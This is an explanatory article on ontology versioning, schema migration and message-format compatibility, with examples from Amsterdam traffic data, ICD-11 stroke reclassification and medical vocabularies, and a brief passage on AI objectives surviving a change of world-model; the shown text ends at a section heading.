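# Ontology versioning, schema migration and AI objectives that must survive a change of world-model

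## What are ontologies and schemas, and why do they have to change?

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit, machine-readable statement of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. A schema is the declared structure of a database: its tables, columns and the constraints on their contents. Biologists describe genes with ontologies, hospitals code diagnoses with similar medical classifications, and almost every business keeps its records under some schema. People have to revise all of these from time to time, while records made under the old version stay in use. Ontology versioning means keeping successive versions of an ontology distinct and usable. Schema migration means moving stored data, and the programs that use it, from one version of a schema to another.

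The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. AI researchers adopted it in the 1980s. It was given a technical definition in the early 1990s, as part of an effort to set standards for exchanging knowledge between systems: an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, explains that a conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relationships that people presume to exist in some area of interest.

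### Roads and canals in Amsterdam

Klein and Fensel, in *Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web* (2001), use the example of an ontology of traffic connections in Amsterdam. Its classes include roads, cycle tracks, canals and bridges. A class is a kind of thing, and its members are particular things of that kind. An axiom is a statement that the designers lay down as true of the classes, for instance that nothing is both a road and a canal. Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues, in *Ontology change* (2007), write an ontology as a pair ⟨S, A⟩, where S is the vocabulary and A is the set of axioms that fix how to read it. The axioms let a program infer facts that nobody entered. For example, if it has the fact that the Singel is a canal, it can work out that the Singel is not a road.

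Records about particular things, such as the Singel canal and the Torensluis bridge that crosses it, are instance data. Each class also has an identifier, a permanent code or web address that is separate from its label. An editor can therefore change the label from "Bridge" to "Brug" without having to update the records that point to the class.

A city engineer could keep the same information in a relational database. The schema would declare a table of canals and a table of bridges. The bridge table would have columns for each bridge's key, its name and the canal it crosses, and a constraint would require any canal named there to appear in the canal table. Each row of the bridge table describes one bridge. A query is a question about the stored data, written in a formal language, such as `SELECT name FROM bridges WHERE canal = 'Singel'`. If the engineer later notices that some bridges cross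 the Amstel, which is a river, and renames the column from "canal" to "waterway", this query will fail even though the bridges themselves have not changed.

Rows in a table must obey the schema's constraints, much as statements in an ontology's vocabulary must be consistent with its axioms. According to Gruber, schemas and ontologies differ in their level of abstraction. The database's designer invented the key that identifies a bridge in the table, and nothing in the city corresponds to it. An ontology's designer can state that bridges cross canals without deciding how a computer stores either one.

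### Three causes of change

If an ontology is a specification of a shared conceptualization of a domain, change can start in the domain, the conceptualization or the specification. Klein and Fensel built their account of ontology change on this observation.

Their simplest example of a change in the domain is the merger of two university departments. A fuller example is Dutch higher education, which once had only universities. Later a second type of institution appeared, the HBO, which offers professional education. An ontology of Dutch education then needed classes for professional education and the HBO, and an axiom that academic and professional education do not overlap.

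People can also come to think differently about a domain that has not changed. To a cyclist in Amsterdam a bridge is a way across a canal, while to a bargeman it is an obstacle that slows him down, so an ontology adapted from cycling to shipping has to define a bridge differently. In medicine, the World Health Organization's tenth International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) counted an episode as a stroke if the symptoms lasted at least 24 hours or ended in death. ICD-11 also counts shorter episodes when brain imaging confirms a lesion. Pantoja-Ruiz, Emmett and colleagues (2026), in *National impact of ICD-11 stroke reclassification on projected incidence*, classified the same South London patients under both definitions and applied the resulting rates to the whole United Kingdom. They project about 4.2% more strokes, or 2,771 additional cases a year, with no change in anybody's health.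 The size of the effect is uncertain because the projection assumes that London's rates and access to MRI scanners hold everywhere. A study in Geneva, where nearly every patient gets an MRI scan, found a rise of 18.3%. An analyst who compared stroke counts from before and after the change without knowing about it would mistake the new definition's effect for a rise in disease.

ICD-11 also moved stroke from the chapter on cardiovascular diseases to the chapter on diseases of the nervous system. *Pathophysiology and Treatment of Stroke* attributes the move to long advocacy by clinicians, and reports that stroke researchers had lacked access to funds for neurological disease because of the old placement. So a class's place in a hierarchy can affect decisions outside the software, such as who gets research funding.

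The remaining cause is a change in the language the ontology is written in. Klein and Fensel wrote their Dutch example in OIL, an early ontology language in which a designer can declare two classes disjoint, meaning that they share no members. RDF Schema, a simpler language for describing data on the web, cannot express disjointness. Anyone who moved the Dutch ontology into RDF Schema would keep all the class names but lose the disjointness axiom, and a program could then file a course as both academic and professional without raising an error. Klein and Fensel set this cause aside because a translation is supposed to preserve meaning and usually serves another system, though they concede in a footnote that the meaning often shifts in practice.

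Flouris and colleagues collected a longer list of reasons from the literature. Designers discover a flaw or a contradiction, users want new functions, or several teams have built parts that must now fit together. Schemas change for similar reasons. In an example from *Back to the Future* (Tang and Wang, 2026), someone first asks which computer science courses an engineering school offers in 2026, and the database needs tables for courses, departments and offerings. The next question is which of those courses a certain student takes and how many credits each carries. Now the course table needs a column for credits, and the database needs new tables for students and enrolments. The schema has to change because people want to know more, even though nothing at the university has changed. An ontology may also have to change because another ontology it depends on has changed. This reason is on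 Flouris and colleagues' list too, but it doesn't fit neatly under the three causes, since the ontology's own designers may not have learned anything new or changed their minds.

### Why ontologies looked harder to revise than schemas

Database researchers had worked on schema change since the 1980s, and people studying ontology change borrowed heavily from their work. By 2004, however, specialists had come to believe that ontologies were harder to revise than schemas.

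Database users mostly want rows and seldom look at the schema, whereas ontology users often query the ontology itself. For example, they may ask which kinds of traffic connection there are or which classes fall under Bridge. An editor who moves a class in the hierarchy changes the answers to such questions, even if the records about actual bridges stay the same.

Formal meaning makes these problems worse. In a traditional schema, much of the meaning is in column names and the designers' heads, where programs can't act on it. Programs can act on axioms, so one edit can alter conclusions about classes the editor never looked at. Add the axiom that whatever a bridge carries is a road, and a program will conclude that the cycle track on a bridge is a road. If under an older axiom nothing can be both a road and a cycle track, the ontology now contains a contradiction. Klein and Fensel worried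 that on the web, such an edit would take effect without a human reader to notice the problem. People can use background knowledge to spot an odd combination, but the programs Klein and Fensel had in mind could not.

The owner of a company database could in principle change the schema, convert the data and repair the programs over one weekend. But once somebody publishes an ontology, other people annotate their data with it, build software around it and import it into their own ontologies. Flouris and colleagues point out that the designers cannot know who uses which part or for what purpose, and so cannot predict what a given change will break. Nobody has the authority to make all these users upgrade on the same day. Some will upgrade late and some never will, so old versions have to remain available.

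Finally, ontologies blur the line between a class and an instance, whereas a relational database keeps table definitions separate from rows. Wikidata, a public knowledge base, stores its classes alongside everything else. "Monarch of Italy" is a class whose members are kings, and is itself an instance of the class "hereditary title". This is sensible, but at scale people lose track of which level a class belongs to. In *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024) counted between about 115,000 and 19 million classes, depending on whether they required a class to have an instance or accepted other signs. They found 3,238 "third-order" classes, whose members are classes of classes. Of these, 3,159 were also recorded as second-order, which is impossible for any class that has members. The class of human beings had problems too, partly because editors had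 entered several humans as instances of themselves. In a collection like this, it is hard to tell whether an edit changes the structure or only the data.

Much of the contrast has faded since 2004, mostly because databases have become more like ontologies. Central ownership has weakened. In a data mesh, a company hands its data to the business teams that produce them. The fashion retailer Zalando did this after its central store ran into poor data quality and unclear ownership (*Data Architectures and their Technical Requirements (DATER)*, 2026). Unknown users are also a familiar problem. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a shift towards designing data around published, versioned contracts, partly to cope with "undeclared consumers", programs that read data without the owner's knowledge. Nobody is in charge of a public data portal as a whole. *Data Agents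 Need a Map* (Koutras, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the datasets on New York City's portal record the same six-character school code under many different column names.

AI systems now read schemas too. Koutras and colleagues study data agents, which answer questions by finding and combining tables. These agents often use a language model to read the schemas and some sample values before they write a query, so a misleading column name can produce a wrong answer. Companies have responded by adding semantic layers, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as formally specified mappings between the concepts users have in mind and the physical schema. *The Value Semantics Layer* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) proposes also attaching to each column a statement of which operations make sense on it. If someone asks for accounts with a sustained negative balance, the paper's prototype rejects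 a query that only picks out single rows below zero and requires one that follows each account over time. Semantic descriptions still cover few tables. Koutras and colleagues cite the database company Snowflake, which has them for under 5% of nearly ten thousand of its own tables.

The distinction between class and instance has held up better. Even Tang and Wang, who propose a database whose schema grows with every question, keep the schema and the rows as separate objects. Schema change, however, was never a solved problem. Deshpande (2026), in *Living Databases*, calls it a "constant pain point for decades" and observes that almost no commercial database supports it in a flexible and general way. Software on top of the database handles most of the work.

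### Facts, interpretations and the ontology itself

The world can change without requiring a change in the ontology. *5W1H+Which* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for indexing documents that its designers have not yet tested, separates changes in the facts, in the interpretation of a record and in the ontology itself. In the nineteenth century, Amsterdam filled in the Rozengracht, a canal, and made it a street. The facts changed, so the record of the Rozengracht needs an end date for its time as a canal, but the class Canal stays the same. Now suppose a cataloguer has filed the Torensluis, a bridge, as a lock because "sluis" is the Dutch word for one. Correcting the entry changes only the interpretation of a record. Dividing the class Bridge into fixed and movable bridges would change the ontology itself, and someone would then have to decide where each existing bridge record belongs.

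Liu and colleagues give the example of a computing service that a company moves from its own server to the cloud. A record from September 2026 places the service on the local server, and a plan schedules the move for 1 January 2027. The move takes effect on 3 January, and the system receives confirmation on 5 January. If asked on 4 January where the service runs, the system should answer that it has no verified information, because the plan doesn't show that the move happened. If asked on 6 January where the service ran on 4 January, it should answer "in the cloud". Overwriting the old label would lead to wrong answers about the past, and leaving it alone would mean that the rules for local servers were still applied to a cloud service. Retiring one local server is also no reason to delete the class of local servers. If the designers later divide cloud services into managed and self-managed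 ones, that change doesn't show which kind this service was, so the old record should stay under the broader class until someone finds evidence.

The same limit applies to stroke. A hospital can reclassify an old case under ICD-11 only if its staff recorded how long the symptoms lasted and what the scan showed. Some records in the South London register lacked the duration, and Pantoja-Ruiz and colleagues' projected increase ranged from 4.1% to 5.3% depending on how they handled those records.

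Artificial agents face a similar problem, with goals instead of stored records. A world-model is an agent's representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. An objective is what people intend an AI system to bring about, and they have to write it in some vocabulary, often that of a particular world-model. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the objective may refer to things that have no counterpart in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this an ontological crisis. It leaves open what the agent should then pursue and who decides. Agents that revise their own world-models already exist. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes one that plays unfamiliar games without knowing the rules or the goal. As it plays, it rewrites its object types,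 its account of how they behave and its guess at the goal. It cleared 20 of the 25 public games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In those games, a wrong guess about the goal soon shows up as a missing reward. That correction may not be there when people have written an objective in advance and the agent misreads it under a new model.

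## What makes a new version compatible with the old one?

A new version of an ontology or schema is backward compatible if data, queries or programs made for the old version still work with it. This definition doesn't specify which of these must keep working, and a revision can be compatible with the old data but not the old queries. When the Amsterdam engineer renamed the column "canal" to "waterway", every bridge record survived, but the query about the Singel failed.

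In 2004 Natalya Noy and Michel Klein, co-author of the Amsterdam example, proposed testing an ontology's new version along four dimensions:

- **Instance data:** no record loses information in the move to the new version.
- **Queries about the ontology:** a question such as "which classes fall under Road?" returns at least the answers it returned before.
- **Consequences:** whatever a program could infer from the old version, it can still infer from the new one.
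- **Consistency:** the new version introduces no contradiction.

Dutch cities have cycle streets, where cars may drive but only as guests. Suppose an editor adds a class Cycle Street to the Amsterdam ontology, under both Road and Cycle Track. This edit passes all four tests. No existing record changes, the question about Road returns its old answers plus one more, the old inferences can still be drawn, and there are no contradictions. A cataloguer then files a few streets under the new class.

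Months later a second editor, who hasn't noticed the new class, declares Road and Cycle Track disjoint. Every street under Cycle Street is both a road and a cycle track, which the new axiom forbids, so the consistency test fails. To fix this, someone has to remove those streets from one of the two classes, so the instance-data test fails too.

The edit still passes the other two tests. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program can draw all the old conclusions, along with every false one. Queries about the ontology go wrong even if nobody has entered any streets yet. Cycle Street can no longer have any members, and in logic a class that cannot have members is a subclass of every class. A reasoner, a program that works out what a set of axioms implies, will therefore list Cycle Street among the subclasses of Canal. Noy and Klein's query and consequence tests check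 only for lost answers, so they don't catch a version that adds wrong ones.

A new version can also keep every record but lose inferences. If an editor deletes the axiom that nothing is both a road and a canal, no record changes and no contradiction appears, but a program can no longer infer that the Singel, a canal, is not a road. The deletion would affect a route planner that relied on this inference, but not an archive that only stores the records.

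### Edits that lose data

Noy and Klein also went through the edits that people make to ontologies and sorted them by their effect on instance data. Their vocabulary includes slots. A slot is a property that members of a class can have, such as the height of a bridge. The main entries in their table come to this:

| Edit | Effect on instance data | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Create a class or slot | Preserves it | No existing record uses the new element |
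| Attach a slot to a class | Preserves it | Records gain an empty slot |
| Move a slot from a class up to its superclass | Preserves it | Members of the class inherit the slot |
| Gather several slots into a new class, such as street and postcode into Address | Preserves it if somebody translates the data | Each old record needs a new address record |
| Delete a class or slot | Can lose data | Records lose their class or their values |
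| Move a slot from a class down to a subclass | Can lose data | Members outside the subclass lose their values |
| Declare two classes disjoint | Can lose data | Nothing can stay in both classes |

These are worst cases. Declaring Road and Canal disjoint loses nothing if no record belongs to both, which an editor can check in the data.

An editor also can't rate a large change by adding up the ratings of its parts. Suppose Road has a slot for the speed limit, and the city wants to record limits for boats on canals too. An editor could remove the slot from Road and then attach it to the superclass Traffic Connection. If a program converts the data after each edit, it deletes every road's speed limit at the first step and creates an empty slot at the second. If the editor instead moves the slot in one operation, the ontology ends up the same, but the roads inherit the slot from Traffic Connection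 and keep their values. Someone reading a log that listed only the two small edits would wrongly conclude that the move loses data.

### Conservative extensions

An editor who only adds axioms automatically passes the consequence test, at least in description logics, the languages behind the standard Web Ontology Language (OWL). Jung and Knorr (2025) explain in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* that adding a statement in such a logic never invalidates an earlier inference, whereas in logic programming it can. However, the new axioms may still imply something unintended about the old terms.

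Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed a test for this, using an idea from mathematical logic. Let T₁ be the old ontology and T₂ the added axioms. Then T₁ ∪ T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if, for all concepts C and D built only from the vocabulary of T₁,

T₁ ⊨ C ⊑ D if and only if T₁ ∪ T₂ ⊨ C ⊑ D.

Here ⊨ means "entails" and C ⊑ D means that every C is a D, where C and D can be compound concepts such as "bridge that crosses only canals". In other words, the new axioms entail nothing new in the old vocabulary, though they may entail any amount about the terms they introduce.

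In the paper's example, an ontology has the axiom that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a class for her own service, which takes an integer and an array as inputs, and an axiom that no integer is an array. This extension is conservative. Next she adds that her service also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. The ontology now implies that the service has an input of neither type. That conclusion uses only terms that existed before this edit, so the edit is not conservative.

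Ghilardi and colleagues' procedure can explain such a failure by producing a witness concept, which is a description that something could satisfy before the edit but nothing can satisfy after it. In this case the witness is "an instance of my web service whose inputs are all integers or arrays", so the developer knows to check any program that expects only those two types.

Whether an extension is conservative depends on the language as well as the edit. Suppose an ontology has the axiom that every bridge has an abutment, the structure that supports it at one end. An editor adds that every bridge has a left-bank abutment and a right-bank abutment, and that no abutment is both. It follows that every bridge has at least two abutments. ALC, the basic description logic that Ghilardi and colleagues studied, cannot express "at least two", so in ALC the extension is conservative. In a richer logic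 that can express it, the same extension is not conservative.

Checking compatibility can take a long time. In ALC the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, so the worst-case running time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n reflects the size of the input. For n = 10 that is a number of 309 digits. However, the double exponential applies only to the size of the added axioms. In the size of the old ontology the time is singly exponential, as it is for ordinary reasoning in ALC. Checking a few axioms added to a large ontology therefore takes little more time than the checks that reasoners already run. When two large ontologies are merged, the additions are themselves large, so the double exponential still matters. A witness concept can also be far too long for anyone to read, since in the worst case its length is triply exponential in the size of the additions.

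The cost varies a good deal with the language:

- In EL, a lightweight logic in which subclass questions are easy to decide, Lutz and Wolter, in *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, found that the conservative-extension test still takes exponential time in the worst case.
- Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, added counting and inverse relations to ALC, and the problem stayed at 2EXPTIME. Once the language can also name individuals, the problem becomes undecidable.

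OWL has all three of these features, so no program can give the right answer for every pair of OWL ontologies. Developers of practical tools restrict the language instead. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter describe a tool that finds logical differences between versions of an ontology written in an extended form of EL without circular definitions. They tried it on versions of the NCI ontology, a large cancer vocabulary. Another approach is to compute a uniform interpolant, a statement of everything that the new version implies in the old vocabulary, and check whether the old version already implied it. But Jung and Knorr caution that in many of these logics such a statement does not always exist.

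Even when the test is practical to run, a good revision will often fail it. If an edit introduces no new terms, its axioms are statements in the old vocabulary, so the extension is conservative only if the old ontology already entailed them, which would make them redundant. Any edit that adds a missing fact about old terms therefore fails. For example, the axiom that nothing is both a road and a canal is worth adding because it lets a program conclude that the Singel, a canal, is not a road, but that new conclusion is also why the edit fails the test.

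Ghilardi and colleagues accept this and leave the developer to judge whether a new consequence is intended. They also define a version of the test that protects only a chosen part of the vocabulary. A team could use it to keep a shared core unchanged while allowing new consequences elsewhere, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the old ontology too.

Conservative extension also applies only to additions, and many revisions replace something. ICD-11's definition of stroke, for instance, replaced ICD-10's. A comparison of what the two versions imply about stroke would show a difference that the revision was meant to make.

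### Messages between programs that upgrade at different times

People who design message formats ask the narrower question of whether a program can read data that another program wrote under a different version of the schema. A message is a record, made up of fields such as a name and a number, that one program sends to another or writes to a log. The sender and the receiver may belong to different teams, and even a single team cannot rely on upgrading both at once. *Proto Best Practices*, a guide to Google's Protocol Buffers message format, points out that one side may have to return to its old version after an upgrade.

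Confluent, whose schema registry checks new schema versions before accepting them, distinguishes three kinds of compatibility. Under backward compatibility, a program with the new schema can read data written with the old one. Under forward compatibility, a program with the old schema can read data written with the new one. Full compatibility requires both.

Confluent's example is a user record with a name and a favourite number. The new schema adds a favourite colour, with "green" as the default. A program with the new schema fills in green when it reads an old record, and a program with the old schema ignores the colour in a new record, so the change is fully compatible. Without the default, a new program would have nothing to put in the missing field, and the change would only be forward compatible. If the new schema dropped the favourite number, new programs could ignore it in old records,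 but old programs would look for it in new records and fail.

The default value makes old records readable, but it also assigns a favourite colour to people who were never asked for one. For fields with a fixed list of values, the Protocol Buffers documentation advises making the first value "unspecified" and giving it no other meaning, so that a program can tell a missing answer from a real one.

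The kind of compatibility also determines whether readers or writers must upgrade first. If a change is only backward compatible, readers must upgrade before anyone writes new messages. If it is only forward compatible, writers must upgrade first, and operators must keep old data away from the upgraded readers. Confluent makes backward compatibility its default mainly so that a program can reread a stored stream from the start.

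By default, however, Confluent's registry compares a new schema only with the latest version, which doesn't guarantee compatibility with earlier ones. Suppose version 1 has no colour field, version 2 adds one with a default, and version 3 keeps the field but removes the default. Each version can read data from the one before it, but a program using version 3 to read a version 1 record finds neither a colour nor a default. The specification for Avro, a widely used message format, requires an error in this case. Software may not follow that rule, however. A user reported to Apache Parquet, a project for storing large tables, that its Avro software seemed to ignore it. The transitive setting in Confluent's registry catches the problem earlier by checking a new schema against all previous versions.

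Adding a value to a list of allowed values can stop old programs from reading new data. If a waterway can be a canal or a river and the new schema adds "lake", an old Avro program used to stop with an error when it read a lake. One user complained in Apache Avro's *use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value* that nobody could ever add a value without breaking old programs. Avro 1.9.0 introduced a fallback value for such cases, which its developers labelled an incompatible change.

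#### Why a retired field number stays retired

The formats differ in how they identify a field. According to Apache Avro's *Documentation*, a program reading data always has the schema used to write it, so the program can match old and new fields by name. A binary Protocol Buffers message identifies each field only by number, so a developer can change a field's name without affecting stored messages.

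Suppose field 3 of a user record holds a private telephone number. The developers delete the field and later reuse number 3 for the nickname shown on the user's public page. When the new program reads an old record, it treats the telephone number as a nickname and publishes it. Both fields are text, so nothing in the record could reveal the mistake. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (editions)* lists leaked personal data and data corruption among the consequences of reusing a field number, and describes an outright error as the best case.

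For this reason, developers should put the number of a deleted field on a reserved list, so that the compiler rejects any attempt to reuse it. The Protocol Buffers documentation advises this even for a field that nobody seems to use, because old messages may survive in a log and another server may still run the old code. Reserving a number also has little downside, since a message type can have more than 500 million field numbers.

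#### Readable data and working programs

Even a change to a single field can leave data readable but alter its values. Suppose a developer widens a whole-number field from 32 bits to 64. Old programs can still read the messages, but they discard the part of a large number that doesn't fit, so 4,294,967,301 becomes 5. Protocol Buffers classes this change as only conditionally safe. The developer has to keep writing numbers that fit in 32 bits until every program has the new schema, and can't verify that every program has it once people outside the organisation use the schema. Confluent's compatibility table nevertheless lists both widening and narrowing such a field as fully compatible in Protocol Buffers. Its registry checks whether the data remain readable, and the loss of digits happens afterwards.

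Google has stricter rules for its own programming interfaces. It forbids changing a field's type even when the stored data would remain readable, because developers generate code from the schema and a new type can change that code in ways that break programs built on it.

An old program can also damage data that it only passes along. Protocol Buffers normally keeps fields the program doesn't recognise and includes them when the program forwards the message. But those fields are lost if the program converts the message to JSON, a common text format, or copies it field by field. This can happen even when both the sender and the final receiver are up to date.

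### What OWL lets a publisher declare

A schema registry can reject a bad version automatically because its rules compare fields, types and defaults. OWL 2, the current version of the Web Ontology Language, relies on statements by the publisher instead. An ontology can have a version IRI, a web address that identifies one particular release, alongside the general address for the current one. With the annotation `owl:priorVersion` the publisher points to an earlier release. With `owl:backwardCompatibleWith` or `owl:incompatibleWith` the publisher also declares how the two releases relate. (There is a separate marker, `owl:deprecated`, for individual terms.)

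Annotations do not affect what an OWL ontology entails, so no reasoner checks these declarations. The editor who made Road and Cycle Track disjoint could label the new version backward compatible, and a reasoner would report the contradiction in the data without connecting it to the label. The first OWL standard, from 2004, described backward compatibility as a promise that all identifiers from the earlier version keep their intended interpretations. A reasoner could not verify that promise even in principle, because it has access only to the axioms, not to the designers' intentions.

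The OBO Foundry, a community that sets common rules for biological and medical ontologies, concentrates on keeping each release available, which is easier to enforce than compatibility. OBO Foundry's *Versioning (principle 4)* requires every official release to have its own version IRI, an address that must always lead to that exact file. Maintainers may not alter a released file, even to fix a bug, and must publish the correction as a new release. An automatic check confirms that the address leads to a file with the matching version identifier, but it doesn't test whether the release is compatible with the one before. If a new release breaks users' work, they can keep using the old file, but they will miss later corrections.

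## When does a revised concept remain the same concept?

An editor who wants to revise a concept can edit the existing entry, or keep it and create a new one with a new identifier. Old records point to the old identifier, so the choice affects how later readers will interpret those records. Medical informatics settled on the rule that a concept's meaning must never change after the concept is created, although its name and status may. People who accept this rule still disagree about what a concept's meaning is, and therefore about which edits change it.

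### Concept permanence

Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) lists twelve properties that a medical vocabulary needs if many different programs are to use it. One is that each concept has exactly one meaning. "MI" fails this test because it could stand for myocardial infarction, mitral insufficiency or medical informatics. A second property, concept permanence, follows from the first. Editors may change a concept's preferred name or mark the concept as inactive, but they may not change its meaning, because people may need to interpret records coded years earlier.

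Suppose a vocabulary has a concept called "pacemaker", and its editors want to add another for percutaneous pacemakers, whose wires pass through the skin. Cimino allows them to rename the old concept "implantable pacemaker", on the grounds that this is what it meant all along.

The editors may not, however, rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C". In 1980 doctors gave this diagnosis to patients who seemed to have viral hepatitis but tested negative for hepatitis A and B. Virologists identified the hepatitis C virus only in 1989. It had caused most of the cases that followed blood transfusions, but other cases had different causes, such as the hepatitis E virus. Renaming the concept would turn every old record into a diagnosis of hepatitis C, which no doctor had made and which would be false for some patients. The editors can't delete the old concept either, even if doctors have stopped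 using it, because the old records would then point to nothing.

Renaming the pacemaker concept "implantable pacemaker" is safe only if doctors had used the old concept just for implanted devices. If some had also used it for temporary external ones, the new name would misdescribe those patients. So before applying the rule, editors have to find out what the old entry meant, and often the best evidence is how people used it.

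The rule is now standard. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* describes the twelve properties as foundational requirements for clinical terminologies. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records, follows the rule. According to SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a code's meaning never changes, but editors may inactivate a code and replace it with a more precise one if medical knowledge changes.

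Concept permanence keeps old records interpretable, but a search may still miss them. In another of Cimino's examples, a patient has pneumonia in the lower lobe of the left lung. The vocabulary has no concept for that, so the doctor selects "Pneumonia" and adds the modifier "Left Lower Lobe". Later the editors add the concept "Left Lower Lobe Pneumonia". No meaning has changed, but a search for the new concept will miss the earlier patient. If the new concept is formally defined as a pneumonia whose site is the left lower lobe, a program can match that definition to the old pair of codes and find the patient. The same method can't sort the hepatitis records, because they don't specify which virus the patient had.

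### Identifiers that carry no meaning

An identifier that is separate from the concept's name can still describe the concept. Many vocabularies have used codes that show a concept's place in the hierarchy. For example, concept 1000 might be the parent of 1200, which is the parent of 1280. People can learn to read such codes, and searching for codes that begin with 1 finds the whole branch.

Cimino raises several problems with codes that record a concept's place in the hierarchy. A four-digit decimal code allows only four levels, with at most ten concepts under each parent. Moving a concept also changes its code, and editors do need to move concepts, as ICD-11's editors did with stroke. Some concepts belong in two places. Hepatorenal syndrome is kidney failure in patients with severe liver disease, so it belongs under both kidney disease and liver disease, but its code can begin with only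 one prefix.

He therefore recommends identifiers that reveal nothing about the concept. Editors store the concept's position in the hierarchy separately, where they can change it. He also considers reusing an old code a bad kind of change, for much the same reason that Protocol Buffers developers reserve the numbers of deleted fields.

### Catch-all terms

Editors can also change a concept's meaning without touching its entry. Many vocabularies contain catch-all terms with the phrase "not elsewhere classified". Suppose that under viral hepatitis a vocabulary lists hepatitis A, hepatitis B and "viral hepatitis, not elsewhere classified". Let P be the set of all cases of viral hepatitis, and let S₁, …, Sₙ be the sets of cases that the named types cover. The catch-all then covers

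P \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ),

which is every case in P that falls outside all the named types. When the editors add hepatitis C, the union grows and the catch-all shrinks. Records from before the edit may include hepatitis C patients under the catch-all, and later ones should not. As with the stroke counts, the resulting drop in unclassified hepatitis would reflect the edit and not patients' health. Cimino calls this semantic drift and wants vocabularies to reject such terms. SNOMED CT does not allow them.

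"Non-A-non-B hepatitis" is also a definition by exclusion, but it excludes two particular diseases, regardless of what else the vocabulary lists. The term is now obsolete, but adding hepatitis C to the vocabulary did not change its meaning or the cases it covers.

### Principle 19 and the things a term denotes

To follow the permanence rule, an editor needs a way to tell whether a term's meaning has changed. The OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning*, which the community approved as Principle 19 in 2025, requires a term's definition to always denote the same referents, the things in the world that the term refers to. Editors may correct a definition's grammar or clarify its wording, but if a new definition would substantially change the referents, they must create a new term with a new identifier. The same applies to changes to logical axioms, which can also change what a term denotes.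 Developers decide case by case which changes are minor, but must take users' feedback into account.

By this standard ICD-11's "stroke" would need a new identifier, because the new definition covers more cases.

The OBO Foundry also gives an example in which no new term is needed. The Protein Ontology defines a phosphoprotein as "a protein that includes at least one phosphorylated residue", meaning that at least one amino acid in its chain carries a phosphate group. If a study finds 2,000 unknown phosphoproteins, the term keeps the same definition and the same referents, because it already referred to every protein that fits the definition, including those not yet discovered.

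A class can also gain members because the world changes, for example when a city builds a new bridge. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (Fabry, Barton and Ethier, 2025) allows for this by treating the meaning of a term as a function ρ. For each possible state of the world w, ρ(w) is the set of things the term covers in that state. The new bridge changes w and therefore the set ρ(w), but not the function ρ. Two definitions have the same meaning only if ρ₁(w) = ρ₂(w) for every possible w.

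Research sometimes shows that a term refers to nothing. Early chemists, for example, believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. The OBO Foundry lists such a finding as one reason to deprecate a term, which means keeping its identifier but marking the term as no longer to be used.

Terms that denote nothing, such as "phlogiston" and "unicorn", are awkward for a rule about referents, because an editor could swap their definitions without changing the referents of either. The function ρ does distinguish the two, because some possible worlds contain unicorns but no phlogiston. The Foundry advises editors to keep the textual definition of a term they retire, so a reader can still find out what earlier researchers thought they were describing.

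### Do terms denote concepts or kinds?

The philosopher Barry Smith had called for attention to referents long before Principle 19. In *From Concepts to Clinical Reality*, Smith (2006) objected that Cimino never made clear what a concept is. In some passages it is a meaning, much like a set of synonyms. But concepts in Cimino's vocabulary also have relations such as "caused by" and "treated with", which don't fit meanings, since bacteria cause pneumonia, not the meaning of the word "pneumonia".

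Smith also thought that the concept approach made meaning too much a matter of agreement. On that approach, two terms have different meanings if experts agree that they do. But researchers can discover by studying patients rather than words that two terms name the same disease, as happened with bilharzia and schistosomiasis. The objection applies more to Cimino's theory than to his advice to editors. His list of good reasons for changing a vocabulary includes "discovered redundancy", so editors following it could merge the two entries.

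On Smith's realist view, terms should denote universals, the general kinds that exist in the world whether or not anyone has agreed on them. Ideally each term would denote exactly one kind, and each kind would have exactly one term. Real terminologies fall short of this. If N is the set of terms in a terminology at a given time, then

N = N₁ ∪ N> ∪ N<,

where the terms in N₁ denote exactly one kind, those in N> denote several, and those in N< denote none.

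Nobody knows exactly where the boundaries between these sets lie, since editors who knew would already have fixed the faulty terms. Smith proposes looking for the boundaries in health records. Every individual disorder, such as one patient's tumour, would get its own identifier. A program would then compare all the cases that doctors had filed under a term:

- If the cases share one pattern, the term probably belongs in N₁.
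- If they fall into a few groups, each with its own pattern, it probably belongs in N>, and editors should consider dividing it.
- If there is no pattern even within groups, it probably belongs in N<.

Smith called this scenario "highly speculative". It depends on records that track each disorder over time, and record systems in 2006 gave identifiers to patients but not to their tumours.

Some terms fail the realist test because they describe the state of somebody's knowledge. Smith's *New Desiderata for Biomedical Terminologies* gives "probable suicide" and "gallbladder calculus without mention of cholecystitis" as examples from an older version of the ICD. The word "probable" only expresses how sure the person who filled in the record was, and doesn't distinguish a kind of death.

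Cimino (2006) replied that terminologies need both concepts and universals, and that the two can coexist. He also added requirements to his list, this time about a terminology's purpose rather than its structure.

Other critics doubted that realism gives ontology builders any practical guidance. *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* points out that both sides agree that the world exists independently of our minds, and that any scientist would agree to build on observations. They disagree only about whether categories also exist independently of our minds, and knowing the answer wouldn't help a biologist define a term. Smith and Ceusters defended realism as a methodology that doesn't depend on whether universals exist in a metaphysical sense. If so, the fair way to judge it is by how well it handles actual revisions.

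#### The hepatitis case

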